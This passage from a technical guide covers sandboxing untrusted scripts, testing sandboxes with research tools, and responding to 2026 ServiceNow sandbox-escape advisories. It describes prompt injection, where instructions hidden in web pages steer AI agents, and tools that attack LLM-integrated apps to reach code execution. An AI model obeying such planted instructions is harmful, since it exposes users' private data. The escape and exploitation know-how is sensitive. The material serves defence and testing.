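Allowing only approved addresses may not be enough, because a script that is allowed to contact a file-sharing service for work could also upload data to an attacker's account there. Wang and Zheng recommend rules that cover the type of request and the path as well as the address. To apply these rules to encrypted connections, the sandbox has to trust a certificate that lets a proxy read the traffic, which some companies will not want.

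AI agents make this harder because they often read outside text, handle private data and send messages in a single task. Instructions hidden in a web page can steer such an agent even if all its code stays in the sandbox. Wang and Zheng suggest dividing the task into stages so that no stage both reads untrusted text and has network access. This works only if the task can be split, and they caution that an early stage can still distort the data it passes on.

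Even a script in a remote virtual machine can return text containing an expression or a template instruction, so the server should check each result's type and size and never pass the result to one of its own evaluators.

### Choosing a boundary

| Who writes the script | What it needs | Suitable boundary | Data and credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guests | To compare a few values | A restricted language in a separate engine instance | Copies of those values; no credentials or network |
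| Guests, or customers sharing a machine | A general-purpose language | A small virtual machine, never shared between customers and new for each guest | Only that customer's or guest's data |
| Employees | Short expressions that run thousands of times | A separate engine instance | A copy of the current record |
| Employees | Python or JavaScript with libraries | A container with system-call limits; gVisor or a virtual machine for sensitive work | Rows the author may read; the server keeps the credentials |
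| An AI model that reads outside text | To run code for one task | gVisor or a small virtual machine, discarded afterwards | Only the task's files; no network access while it holds private data |
| Administrators | To change the platform itself | A separate process, mainly to contain mistakes | Broad powers, with review and logging |

The first column should describe the least trusted person who can influence the script, even if someone else saved it. When an employee imports a workflow template from a stranger, the operator should treat its code as the stranger's. An administrator's script belongs in one of the guest rows if it runs text that a guest supplied.

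## Testing whether a sandbox holds

Testing can catch differences between the installed system and its plan, as well as flaws that nobody suspected. An operator may have planned a container with no credentials, but a setting may have returned to its default, or a developer may have added a convenient function that reaches the database.

The tests should run on a copy of the operator's own system, with invented data and a separate network. Customers of a hosted platform need the vendor's written permission to run them.

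### Writing down what must stay out of reach

Testers need to know what the sandbox should prevent, or they may not recognise a failure. *Sanddriller* (AlHamdan and Staicu, 2023) studied 15 JavaScript sandboxes and identified four aims: a script should not change anything outside the sandbox, use privileged operations such as opening files, hold up the main program with an endless loop, or crash it by using up memory.

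Most of the lighter sandboxes, which run scripts in the application's own process, were not designed to meet the last two requirements. The developers of ses, an implementation of Hardened JavaScript, said users should add their own protection, for example by running each sandbox in a separate process. An operator who didn't know this could leave a gap even if every component worked as intended. The written statement should therefore name the layer responsible for each requirement.

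Testers should also record what each layer of a sandbox depends on. Many of the sandboxes AlHamdan and Staicu tested were built on Node.js's `vm` module, whose documentation warns against using it for untrusted code. When the two researchers reported a fault in the module that affected most of those sandboxes, the Node.js team replied that the module offered no security guarantee, so the sandboxes' developers had to work around the fault themselves.

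For the leave-request platform, part of the statement might look like this:

| A guest's script must not | Layer responsible | How a tester can tell |
|---|---|---|
| Read another employee's record | The server's database query | The name of an invented employee never appears in a result |
| Change an object that trusted libraries use | The interpreter | A program compares those objects before and after each script |
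| Read stored credentials | The container, which holds none | A fake password in the server's credential store never appears in the script's output |
| Connect to the internal network | The container's network rules | A listening program on the test network receives nothing |
| Delay other people's requests by more than a second | Time and memory limits | A timer runs on an ordinary request |

The last row is worth testing too, though it is easy to neglect because a slow server seems less serious than a stolen password. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* reports that AgentDoS, a tool that looks for ways to exhaust an AI agent's resources, found 36 new flaws in 16 of the 20 open source agents tested.

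### Listing what a script can reach

AlHamdan and Staicu's tool, SandDriller, automatically searches the graph of reachable objects for paths out of the sandbox. It adds checks wherever objects pass between a script and the surrounding program. Each check follows an object's prototype chain to see whether it leads outside the sandbox. If it does, SandDriller tries to use the object to change something outside or call a privileged function, so that it reports only confirmed problems. It then shortens the test script to the lines that trigger the problem.

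SandDriller started with 46,606 existing programs from JavaScript's conformance tests and V8's own tests, which cover unusual parts of the language, and generated variants with features common in known escapes. Testing six sandboxes on three versions of Node.js took 17.27 hours. SandDriller recorded 115,085 violations and 48 crashes, affecting five of the six sandboxes. Many had the same cause, and the researchers reduced them by hand to 13 distinct problems.

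A person reading the code might well have missed some of these escapes. One worked only if the script contained an apparently useless line that created an error and did nothing with it. Another, in vm2, worked on two of the three Node.js versions. Version-specific escapes still occur, and GitLab's advisory database lists one in vm2 as affecting only Node.js 25. Testers should therefore test every runtime version in use, and the next version before upgrading to it.

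A platform's developers can save the list of reachable objects for each release and compare it with the previous list. If a new object appears, someone must review that object before the release goes out. On the leave-request platform, the list would have grown from four objects to eight when a developer added `kind`. The listing program has to run inside every evaluator, and it should also list objects that appear only while a script runs, such as errors and the results of function calls.

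### Testing for relatives of a past flaw

A regression test checks that a repaired fault has not come back. After the problem with `kind`, the obvious test submits `request.kind` and checks that the server refuses it. This test will still pass if a developer later adds another alias.

A better test takes the names of all properties from the interpreter itself, so it includes new properties automatically. It tries each property in every way the language allows. With 40 properties, three ways to read them and four starting objects, this makes 480 short formulas, which a server can run in seconds.

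Flaws in similar products are another source of tests. AlHamdan and Staicu took some of the escapes they had found in other sandboxes and tried them on SandTrap, which they had not tested with SandDriller, and three worked. *NodeShield* (2025) reports using SandDriller's published escapes to test a new defence. The defence handled all but two, which it was not designed to cover. The paper gives the number of escapes as both 27 and 29. For platforms with AI agents, *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) provides 116 flaws related to language models that could supply further tests.

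*Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 17 variants of a database injection flaw in different modules of one project, llama_index. It also reports that two tools for training AI models loaded files in the same unsafe way. The first tool reached the dangerous function through direct calls, while the second started a separate command that reached it. A search for the first tool's chain of calls would have missed the flaw in the second. A test for a whole class of flaw should therefore check for the forbidden result, such as a user's file running as code, and try every feature that might produce it.

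Fixes and new protections need the same tests, because the code they add can also have flaws. CSO Online's *13 new critical holes in JavaScript sandbox allow execution of arbitrary code* (2026) reports that vm2's maintainer announced 13 critical flaws in May 2026, and it gives 3.11.2 as the version to install. GCVE's *CVE-2026-44008* (2026) traces one escape fixed in that version to a method that vm2's developers had recently added. The method handled objects from inside and outside the sandbox and could expose some of the application's objects to the script.

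### Searching for flaws nobody has reported

#### Template engines

Fuzzing means generating many inputs and watching for failures. Zhao and colleagues used it to find 135 escape bugs in PHP template engines. Their tool, TEFuzz, started from 1,728 templates, mostly taken unchanged from the engines' documentation and test files. It altered them and checked the PHP code each engine generated for places where a template's text had become an instruction. TEFuzz then produced working attacks for 55 of the bugs.

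TEFuzz found 49 bugs in Latte, three in Smarty and none in Twig. Twig was the only engine the researchers saw sanitizing text according to where it would appear in the generated code. Mustache's language is extremely simple, but the engine still had one bug, which TEFuzz could exploit. Even a small language needs testing, because the program that processes it may contain mistakes. In 120 of the 135 cases, the engine had accepted text that did not fit its own grammar, such as a variable name containing a semicolon.

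#### Gadgets in JavaScript runtimes

Most JavaScript objects inherit from one shared object. In prototype pollution, an attacker adds a property to that object, so trusted code that looks for an optional setting may find the attacker's value instead of nothing. Like the attack on the name-badge library's shared toolbox, prototype pollution needs a gadget to do serious damage.

*Silent Spring* (Shcherbakov, Balliu and Staicu, 2022) looked for gadgets in Node.js itself, since every application that runs on Node.js has them, and found 11. It then studied 15 popular applications and confirmed a total of eight ways to run code remotely in three of them.

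*GHunter* (Cornelissen, Shcherbakov and Balliu, 2024) used the test suites of Node.js and Deno to find more gadgets. Its modified runtimes recorded every property they looked up but did not find. GHunter then supplied a marked value for each property and checked whether the value reached a sensitive operation or caused a crash. On a set of gadgets from *Silent Spring*, GHunter identified 22 of the 25 relevant properties, while the older tool identified 16. GHunter also produced about a third as many candidates to check.

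According to the paper's evaluation, people still spent 46 hours checking 1,238 candidates, about one in ten of which was a real gadget. The introduction gives lower figures for both the hours and the number of candidates.

The developers of both runtimes acknowledged the report, but neither group considers gadgets a threat it defends against. Platform developers therefore can't assume that the runtime developers will remove gadgets, and they also need to test their own fixes. While reviewing past fixes, Cornelissen and colleagues found a serious remote code execution flaw, CVE-2023-31414, caused by an incorrect fix for a gadget.

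#### Frameworks and agents that run model-written code

*Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) describes LLMSmith, a tool that scans the source code of frameworks for building AI applications. It looks for chains of calls that lead from a function offered to developers to one that executes code. It extracted 51 chains from 11 frameworks in about 20 seconds, with a false-positive rate of 13.7%. The team then tested 51 potentially affected applications and successfully attacked 17. A dangerous chain in a framework is therefore a reason to test an application, but it does not show that outsiders can use the chain, because the application may isolate the code or the model may not write what the attacker wants.

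More recent tools test running systems. AgentFuzz, presented in *Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), uses a language model to write ordinary requests for an agent, then keeps and refines the ones that bring the agent closest to a sensitive operation.

*Empirical Security Analysis of Software-based Fault Isolation through Controlled Fault Injection* (Bars, Bernhard and colleagues, 2025) tests a lower layer, V8's heap sandbox. V8's developers intend this sandbox to contain an attacker who has already corrupted part of the engine's memory. The researchers' tool, SBxBrk, simulates such an attacker by altering the data that trusted code reads from the sandbox. Platform developers can apply the same idea to a task runner by replacing it, on a test copy of the platform, with a program that sends malformed results, then checking whether the main server handles them safely.

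| Tool | What the researchers tested | Results |
|---|---|---|
| SandDriller | 6 JavaScript sandboxes | 13 distinct problems |
| TEFuzz | 7 PHP template engines | 135 bugs, 55 with working attacks |
| Silent Spring | Node.js and 15 applications | 11 gadgets and 8 remote code execution flaws |
| GHunter | Node.js and Deno | 56 and 67 gadgets |
| LLMSmith | 11 AI frameworks and 51 applications | 20 framework flaws; 17 applications attacked successfully |
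| AgentFuzz | 20 AI agent applications | 34 new flaws in 14 applications |
| SBxBrk | V8's heap sandbox | 19 ways to bypass it |

### What AI has changed in cost and speed

InfraScope, a system built by Dong and colleagues, uses a group of AI agents to search other projects for flaws similar to a published one, which used to take skilled people a long time. The agents analyse the published flaw, look for the same fault in another project's code, and test suspected flaws in an isolated container where possible.

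The researchers started with eight published flaws and searched 20 projects, including Langflow. InfraScope reported 31 candidates, of which 24 were real flaws. Describing the structure of all 20 projects cost about $0.63 in model fees. According to the comparison with other tools, InfraScope used 51.69 million tokens (the units of text by which AI companies charge), which would cost about $9 at the same average price per token. A general coding agent given the same task used more than seven times as many tokens and found 25 real flaws, but it also reported 39 false ones. None of these figures includes the time people spent checking the results.

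AI models have also become much better at turning a known flaw into a working attack. Anthropic tested this on flaws that its model Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine, all of which Mozilla had since patched. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview in 2026, the newer model succeeded 181 times. Attackers can now do far more with a flaw in a JavaScript engine than they could a few months earlier, so a defender who learns of a flaw in a similar product should check their own for related flaws that day. Even a small vendor can afford to repeat the search for flaws with every release.

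This kind of search can still miss many flaws. InfraScope and the two tools compared with it found 69 real flaws between them, of which InfraScope missed 45. The count excludes flaws that all three tools missed. One reason for InfraScope's misses was a limit of three rounds of inspection per project. In the project with the most misses, it found the relevant flaws after the eighth round, at roughly three times the cost.

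Some of its false reports were about features meant to run code, such as a notebook for authorised users. The agents analysed the code correctly but did not account for who was allowed to use the feature. An operator can reduce these errors by giving the agents the written statement of what must stay out of reach.

### Bringing in outside reviewers

The people who build a sandbox tend to test it against the attacks they had in mind when they designed it. Outside researchers found the 2026 ServiceNow escape and all four n8n expression escapes published between December 2025 and February 2026. A company can hire outside reviewers instead of waiting for a researcher to take an interest.

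The contract should name the systems and accounts reviewers may use, the dates of the work, and whom to call if something breaks. The company should give reviewers the source code, the list of reachable objects and the history of past flaws. An attacker may have months to work these out, while a review often lasts only a week or two.

The reviewers should start from several positions. If they can't get a script past the interpreter's rules, the container around it goes untested, so the company can also give them a program already running inside the container and ask what they can reach from there. Their report should describe the attempts that failed, so that the next reviewers know what this team covered.

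### What 30,000 clean tests show

Suppose a tester generates scripts at random, runs *n* of them, and sees no escape. If *p* is the chance that a random script escapes, and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no escape is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. To find an upper limit for *p* with 95% confidence, the tester sets this chance to 5%:

```
(1 - p)^n      = 0.05
n x ln(1 - p)  = ln(0.05), which is about -3
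p              = about 3/n
```

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small. With 30,000 clean tests, the limit is 3/30,000, or one in 10,000. If the true rate were any higher, the tester would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no escapes.

Real tests rarely meet the conditions. In SandDriller's results for ses, about 321,000 runs produced no security violations or crashes, which would put the limit near one in 107,000. But the programs came from two test suites and many were variants of one another, so they were neither random nor independent. About 60% of the runs also ended in an error or timed out, possibly before the script did anything hard to contain.

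Even a perfect random test would be weak evidence that a sandbox can withstand attackers, because they choose their inputs. Suppose the leave-request platform has a fault that appears only when a formula uses one particular eight-letter name. There are about 209 billion such names, so a tester who tries 30,000 at random has roughly a one in seven million chance of finding the fault. Far fewer than one in 10,000 random names causes an escape, so the calculated limit is correct, but an attacker who finds the name in the source code needs only one attempt.

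The limit therefore describes the risk of an accident, such as an honest customer triggering the fault. More random tests would do little to protect against attackers, because the tester would need about 626 billion of them for a 95% chance of finding this one name, while a reviewer reading the code might find it in an afternoon.

### How far to trust a clean result

Zhao and colleagues tested tplmap, the only template injection scanner they could find, on 18 PHP applications. They gave it 17,424 URLs with 41,940 parameters and ran it for 140 hours, but it reported nothing. They then found template injection in six of the applications by hand. They attribute the misses to the scanner's fixed set of inputs and its reliance on the server's immediate response, which kept it from detecting text that an application stored and ran later.

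A tester can check whether the tools miss flaws in this way by adding a deliberately vulnerable page to the test copy, or temporarily installing an old version with a known flaw, and running the same tools. If they miss the planted fault, their finding nothing elsewhere is very weak evidence that the rest of the system is safe. The test copy must stay off the internet while the fault is in place.

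AlHamdan and Staicu call their tool a sanity check and say that it cannot certify a release, because it can find escapes but cannot prove there are none. A test that finds no escapes can still support a narrower claim. For example, a tester might report that, on one version with listed settings, none of 480 formulas reached a forbidden object and two reviewers with the source code found no escape in ten days. This is useful evidence that a fix works or that an upgrade has not reopened an old hole.

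The test result does not cover untested evaluators, and it may no longer hold after the next upgrade or settings change. It also does not justify removing the container or putting credentials back inside it.

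## Patching and investigating after a flaw is published

Even a well-tested sandbox can have a flaw, and customers are exposed until the vendor fixes it and someone installs the fix. The dates for CVE-2026-6875, the ServiceNow sandbox escape through trusted libraries, show how long this can take.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 April | Searchlight Cyber reports the escape to ServiceNow | 0 |
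| 2 April | ServiceNow has protected its hosted instances | 1 |
| 5 May | Zurich Patch 9, which contains the fix, comes out | 34 |
| 13 July | ServiceNow publishes its advisory | 103 |
| 14 July | Searchlight Cyber publishes its technical account, with a working example | 104 |
| 17 July | A decoy server records the first known attempt | 107 |
| 18 July | The threat intelligence firm Defused reports attacks | 108 |
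| 20 July | Defused corrects its report | 110 |

Self-hosted customers on the Zurich release had 73 days to patch before the first known attempt to exploit the flaw. ServiceNow had not publicly described the flaw for the first 69 of those days, so these customers had little reason to hurry. Press accounts are imprecise about some of these dates. SC Media's *Critical ServiceNow AI flaw exploited days after patch release* dates the patches to 13 July, which would have given self-hosted customers four days.

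### Hosted and self-hosted exposure

All customers were vulnerable for an unknown time before 1 April. After that, hosted customers were protected within a day. A self-hosted customer who installed Zurich Patch 9 on its release date was exposed for 34 days after the report. One who waited for the advisory and then spent two weeks testing the patch was exposed for 117 days, including the ten days after the first known attempt.

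John Strand of Black Hills Information Security told SC Media that this gap is common across the industry. Vendors put most of their engineers on their cloud products, and updates for self-hosted copies need testing in many different customer environments.

Hosted customers should still confirm that their instances are enrolled in ServiceNow's patching programme. ServiceNow's first measure was only a stopgap, and its spokesperson later urged both hosted and self-hosted customers to apply the patches. Kudelski Security's *Three Critical ServiceNow Platform Vulnerabilities Could Allow Arbitrary Execution, Privilege Escalation* (2026) reports that updates for the August flaws reached hosted instances automatically if they were enrolled in the programme.

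### How good the evidence of attacks was

Defused, which runs decoy servers, first reported that someone was exploiting CVE-2026-6875 by a slightly different method from Searchlight Cyber's. Two days later, according to SecurityWeek's *Exploitation of ServiceNow Vulnerability Seen Days After Disclosure*, Defused said a closer look had shown that the methods were identical. The first report had suggested that the attackers could find their own way through the sandbox, but the correction meant they needed only to copy published code.

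Many summaries kept Defused's mistaken first account. Ampcus Cyber's *CVE-2026-6875* warns that detection rules based on the published example will miss the attacks. Forkast, a news site, concluded that "simple patching" was insufficient. That conclusion would not follow even if Defused's first account had been correct, because a patch for the underlying fault can block several methods at once. A customer who believed Forkast might have given the patch a lower priority. Denis Calderone of Suzu Labs relied on the same account when he told SC Media that blocking the known technique was not enough, but his advice to install the patch was still sound.

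Government notices made the evidence of exploitation look broader than it was, because all the reports seem to go back to one firm's decoys. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security attributed its note about exploitation to "open-source reporting", and ThaiCERT's *ServiceNow Warns of Severe RCE Vulnerability in AI Platform Now Exploited* (2026) credited Defused.

The captured request may not have been hostile. Ampcus Cyber describes it as a harmless probe that would have displayed a marker to confirm that code had run. SecurityWeek raised the possibility that security companies were looking for vulnerable systems. On 17 July 2024, a week after the advisories on ServiceNow's template flaws, a Dutch group of volunteer researchers, DIVD (2024), began scanning the internet for vulnerable instances so that it could warn their owners. A decoy could easily have recorded those scans as attacks.

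ServiceNow found no evidence that the 2026 activity involved instances it hosts. But it sees much less of what happens on self-hosted instances, where the patches were most likely to be missing. The public evidence establishes that someone tried the published method, but not that anyone broke into a customer's instance. The attempts were still a good reason to patch immediately, because an attacker whose probes succeed learns which instances to return to.

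### Reading the wording

Advisories are short and can be hard to interpret. For example, the description of the February flaw, CVE-2026-0542, uses the phrase "within the ServiceNow Sandbox", which leaves unclear whether an attacker's code could escape the sandbox. OpenCVE (2026), a database of published flaws, lists the weakness as improper isolation or compartmentalisation, so a barrier probably did fail. But ServiceNow rated the damage to connected systems as "none", which would be odd if the code had reached the general layer and could send commands to a MID Server. When a description is this unclear, it is safer to plan for a full escape.

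The same OpenCVE page shows why customers should open the vendor's own advisory. Its description mentions patches, but the text below reads "No vendor fix or workaround currently provided", and its AI-generated summary gives no range of affected versions. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *ServiceNow security advisory (AV26-174)* (2026), however, lists the fixed releases for four product families.

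Statements about exploitation also vary. ServiceNow wrote that it was "not currently aware" of "malicious exploitation" of CVE-2026-18885, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-18885* (2026). For CVE-2026-18886, which it published the same day, it wrote only "exploitation". The word "malicious" could leave room for tests by researchers, to whom ServiceNow had attributed the table queries of June, or it could equally be careless drafting. Either way, the statements cover only what ServiceNow knew when it wrote them.

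Operators need to read version lists carefully because a patch can be vulnerable even if its number is higher than that of a fixed release. Lutra Security's copy of the CVE-2026-6875 record lists Zurich Patch 7b and Zurich Patch 9 as fixed. Patch 8 comes before Patch 9 and is not listed, so operators should treat it as vulnerable. Ampcus Cyber's table shortens the affected range to everything before 7b, which makes Patch 8 look safe. The record also names no fixed release for the older Xanadu family, but its affected ranges start from version 0, so operators on Xanadu should not assume they were unaffected.

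### What the scores measured

Each CVSS score comes with a vector, a line of abbreviations that records the scorer's answers to a fixed set of questions about the flaw. These answers are often more useful than the score itself. Attackers can exploit all the flaws in this table over the network without any action by another user.

| Flaw | Published | Score | Attack complexity | Login needed | Damage to connected systems |
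|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-0542 | 25 February | 9.2 | High | No | None |
| CVE-2026-6875 | 13 July | 9.5 | High | No | High |
| CVE-2026-6876, as first scored | 27 August | 8.7 | Low | Yes, with few privileges | None |
| CVE-2026-6876, since 1 September | 27 August | 10.0 | Low | No | High |
| CVE-2026-18885, 18886 and 74820 | 27 August | 10.0 | Low | No | High |

The Hacker News points out that CVE-2026-6875 differs from the flaws that scored 10.0 in August only in its attack complexity. The high complexity rating lowered its score by half a point. Under CVSS 4.0, high complexity means that an attacker must get around a protection built into the system. Here, that protection is probably the frozen helper function and the other controls that Searchlight Cyber had to defeat.

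But only the first attacker has to do that work, so defenders should ignore the half point once a working example is public. ThaiCERT reported attacks in the same notice that described exploitation as highly complex.

ServiceNow assigned all these scores itself, because it is the authority that issues CVE numbers for its own products. NIST, the US standards agency that runs the NVD, used to provide independent scores. Since 15 April 2026, according to The Hacker News, NIST has analysed only flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, that affect federal government software, or that fall under a 2021 executive order on critical software. NVD's entry for CVE-2026-6875, dated 13 July, had no NIST score.

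ServiceNow first scored CVE-2026-6876 too low, which looks more like a mistake than a vendor playing down its own flaw. Its text described a guest running code, but its vector required a login. Kudelski Security pointed out the contradiction on 31 August, and OpenCVE's change history shows that ServiceNow raised the score to 10.0 the next day, though it is unclear whether one led to the other. A copy of the entry at INCIBE, last modified on 29 August, still rated the flaw "high". A company that relied on that rating and patched "critical" flaws first would have delayed fixing a sandbox escape that guests could use.

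Even a correct severity score of 10.0 may not apply to every instance, because scorers generally assume that the system is set up in the vulnerable way. According to Kudelski Security, attackers can use CVE-2026-18886 only where an instance has a page that lets guests upload images. An instance with a public self-service portal may have several such pages, but one with none is at much less risk from this flaw.

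### The September flaws

ServiceNow published five more flaws on 24 September. 三村 (2026), in *ServiceNow AI Platformに5件の脆弱性*, reports that four can be exploited without logging in. CVE-2026-13016 could let a guest run SQL statements on the instance's database, and CVE-2026-86860 could let a guest read data and gain further privileges. Both score 9.3. CVE-2026-86858 and CVE-2026-86859 could let guests change or read data. CVE-2026-86857 requires an account. These three score between 8.4 and 8.7.

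None of the five is described as a sandbox escape, so a customer who followed only news about the script sandbox could have missed them. The scores are also hard to compare with August's. Two SQL injection flaws that guests could exploit, CVE-2026-74820 and CVE-2026-13016, scored 10.0 and 9.3, perhaps because ServiceNow rated the damage to connected systems differently. A customer has no reason to patch one less urgently than the other.

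ServiceNow found the September flaws through its own tests, outside reports and its bug bounty programme, according to Security NEXT's *「ServiceNow AI Platform」にSQLiなど複数脆弱性* (2026). As of 27 September, it knew of no malicious exploitation. The September set appears to be ServiceNow's most recent as of early December 2026. It came 28 days after the August set, so a self-hosted customer who patches once a quarter could easily be two sets behind.

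### Responding to a new advisory

The steps below are for self-hosted customers facing a flaw that guests can exploit. Hosted customers can skip installing the patch, but should still check their version and investigate.

An administrator checks whether each instance is patched by comparing its family, patch and hot fix with the vendor's newest advisory, as well as the advisory in the news. The check should include test copies, which often contain real data and receive updates late.

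Kudelski Security recommends treating the patch as an emergency change with shortened testing. The administrator might test logins, public pages and the few workflows the company can't do without, and leave everything else until after the installation, because a broken report is usually easier to fix than a theft of personnel data.

If the patch can't be installed within hours, the administrator should **restrict public access** first. Many instances serve only employees, who can use the company network or a VPN for a few days. If some pages must stay public, the administrator can close those that accept the dangerous kind of input, such as guests' image uploads for CVE-2026-18886. A web traffic filter can block attacks copied from a published example and provides logs, but a skilled attacker may get past it. Arctic Wolf suggests applying the hardening settings in version 7.0 of ServiceNow's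 Security Center baseline.

The organisation should copy its logs to a place where the instance's administrators can't alter them, preferably before the upgrade if this doesn't delay it much. Many systems delete logs after a few weeks, and an attacker with administrator powers may delete them sooner. The copies should include logs from web filters and MID Server hosts. Ampcus Cyber recommends searching back to 13 July for CVE-2026-6875, but it would be better to search back at least to 5 May, when attackers could first have compared a fixed release with an older one.

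**Look for traces of an attack.** The table lists the most useful places to start.

| What to look for | Where | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Script-like text in fields that should hold a name, number or category | Requests to public pages, after decoding them | A researcher's scan, or an old saved filter |
| New administrators, or new roles on old accounts | The user and role tables, compared with a backup | A recent hire or a support case |
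| Commands outside the usual schedule | The MID Server's job queue and its host's own logs | A new discovery job |
| New or altered scripts, scheduled jobs and public endpoints | The instance's change records | Normal development work |

Finding nothing in the web logs is, by itself, weak evidence that no attack occurred. The request that Defused's decoy captured was a POST, which can carry its data in the body, and many web servers don't log request bodies. Investigators should therefore also check accounts and MID Server commands.

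Ampcus Cyber recommends treating an instance as fully compromised if it received a script-like request before it was patched. This will sometimes mean a lot of work investigating a harmless scan, but the team can't tell from the request alone what its sender did next. If the request arrived only after the patch and nothing else looks wrong, the team can record it as a failed attempt.

The team replaces credentials last because an attacker who still has access can read the new ones too. It first removes unknown accounts, altered scripts and active sessions. It then replaces the administrators' passwords, the keys that other programs use to connect to the instance, and every credential the instance stores for other systems.

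The MID Server needs particular care because it can let an attacker back in. MDSec, a firm that carries out simulated attacks for clients, explains that a configuration file on the MID Server holds the credentials for its account on the instance. In one exercise, its team found a stray copy of this file and used the account's data-import role to take full control of the instance. An attacker who had copied such a file before the patch could log in with those credentials afterwards, without any sandbox escape. The administrator should replace the account's password and remove any role that the MID Server doesn't need.

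### When to publish the details

ServiceNow kept quiet about CVE-2026-6875 for 103 days. Calderone defended this in SC Media as "a feature, not a failure", because an escape of this kind is hard to fix cleanly and hosted instances were already safe. His claim that the flaw "was not sitting exposed that whole time" is true of hosted instances, but self-hosted customers had to wait for a fix and then got no public warning that they needed it.

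Keeping quiet about a flaw also gives less protection once a fix is out. Attackers can compare the old and new releases to see what changed, and Roman Sannikov of the security firm iCounter told SC Media that they now use AI to do this faster. The danger is real, although CVE-2026-6875 is not good evidence for his claim because the captured request copied a published example. Other people may also find the flaw independently. A post on Searchlight Cyber's own blog on 20 July describes finding a remote code execution flaw in WordPress with an AI model and $25.

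Technical accounts help defenders in ways that a vendor's advisory does not. ServiceNow's advisory mentioned "certain circumstances" without explaining them. Searchlight Cyber's account showed ServiceNow customers which requests to look for in their logs and why they should audit their callable libraries. It also meant they did not have to take ServiceNow's word for how serious the flaw was. Searchlight Cyber gives its own paying customers checks for new flaws, often weeks or months before publication, so some defenders get help sooner than others.

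The drawback is that the write-up included a working example, which someone used within about three days. Something similar happened with the template flaws of 2024. In both cases, customers who had waited for the advisory had one day before the method became public.

The long silence and the short notice could both have been avoided. ServiceNow could have published a brief warning on 5 May with the fixed version, the severity and advice on which public pages to restrict. Searchlight Cyber could then have withheld the working example until a few weeks after the last fixed release. Attackers would have learned in May that there was a flaw to look for, and the most skilled might have found it. But self-hosted customers would have had a reason to install the update, and less skilled attackers would have had no working example to copy.

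The second escape, CVE-2026-6876, may have involved an even longer wait. ServiceNow reserved CVE numbers for both escapes on 22 April but did not publish the second until 27 August, 127 days later. Vendors can reserve numbers in batches, so this does not prove that ServiceNow knew of it in April. Self-hosted customers can't tell which routine update contains a fix like this, so they should install each security release within days, without waiting for an advisory to explain it.
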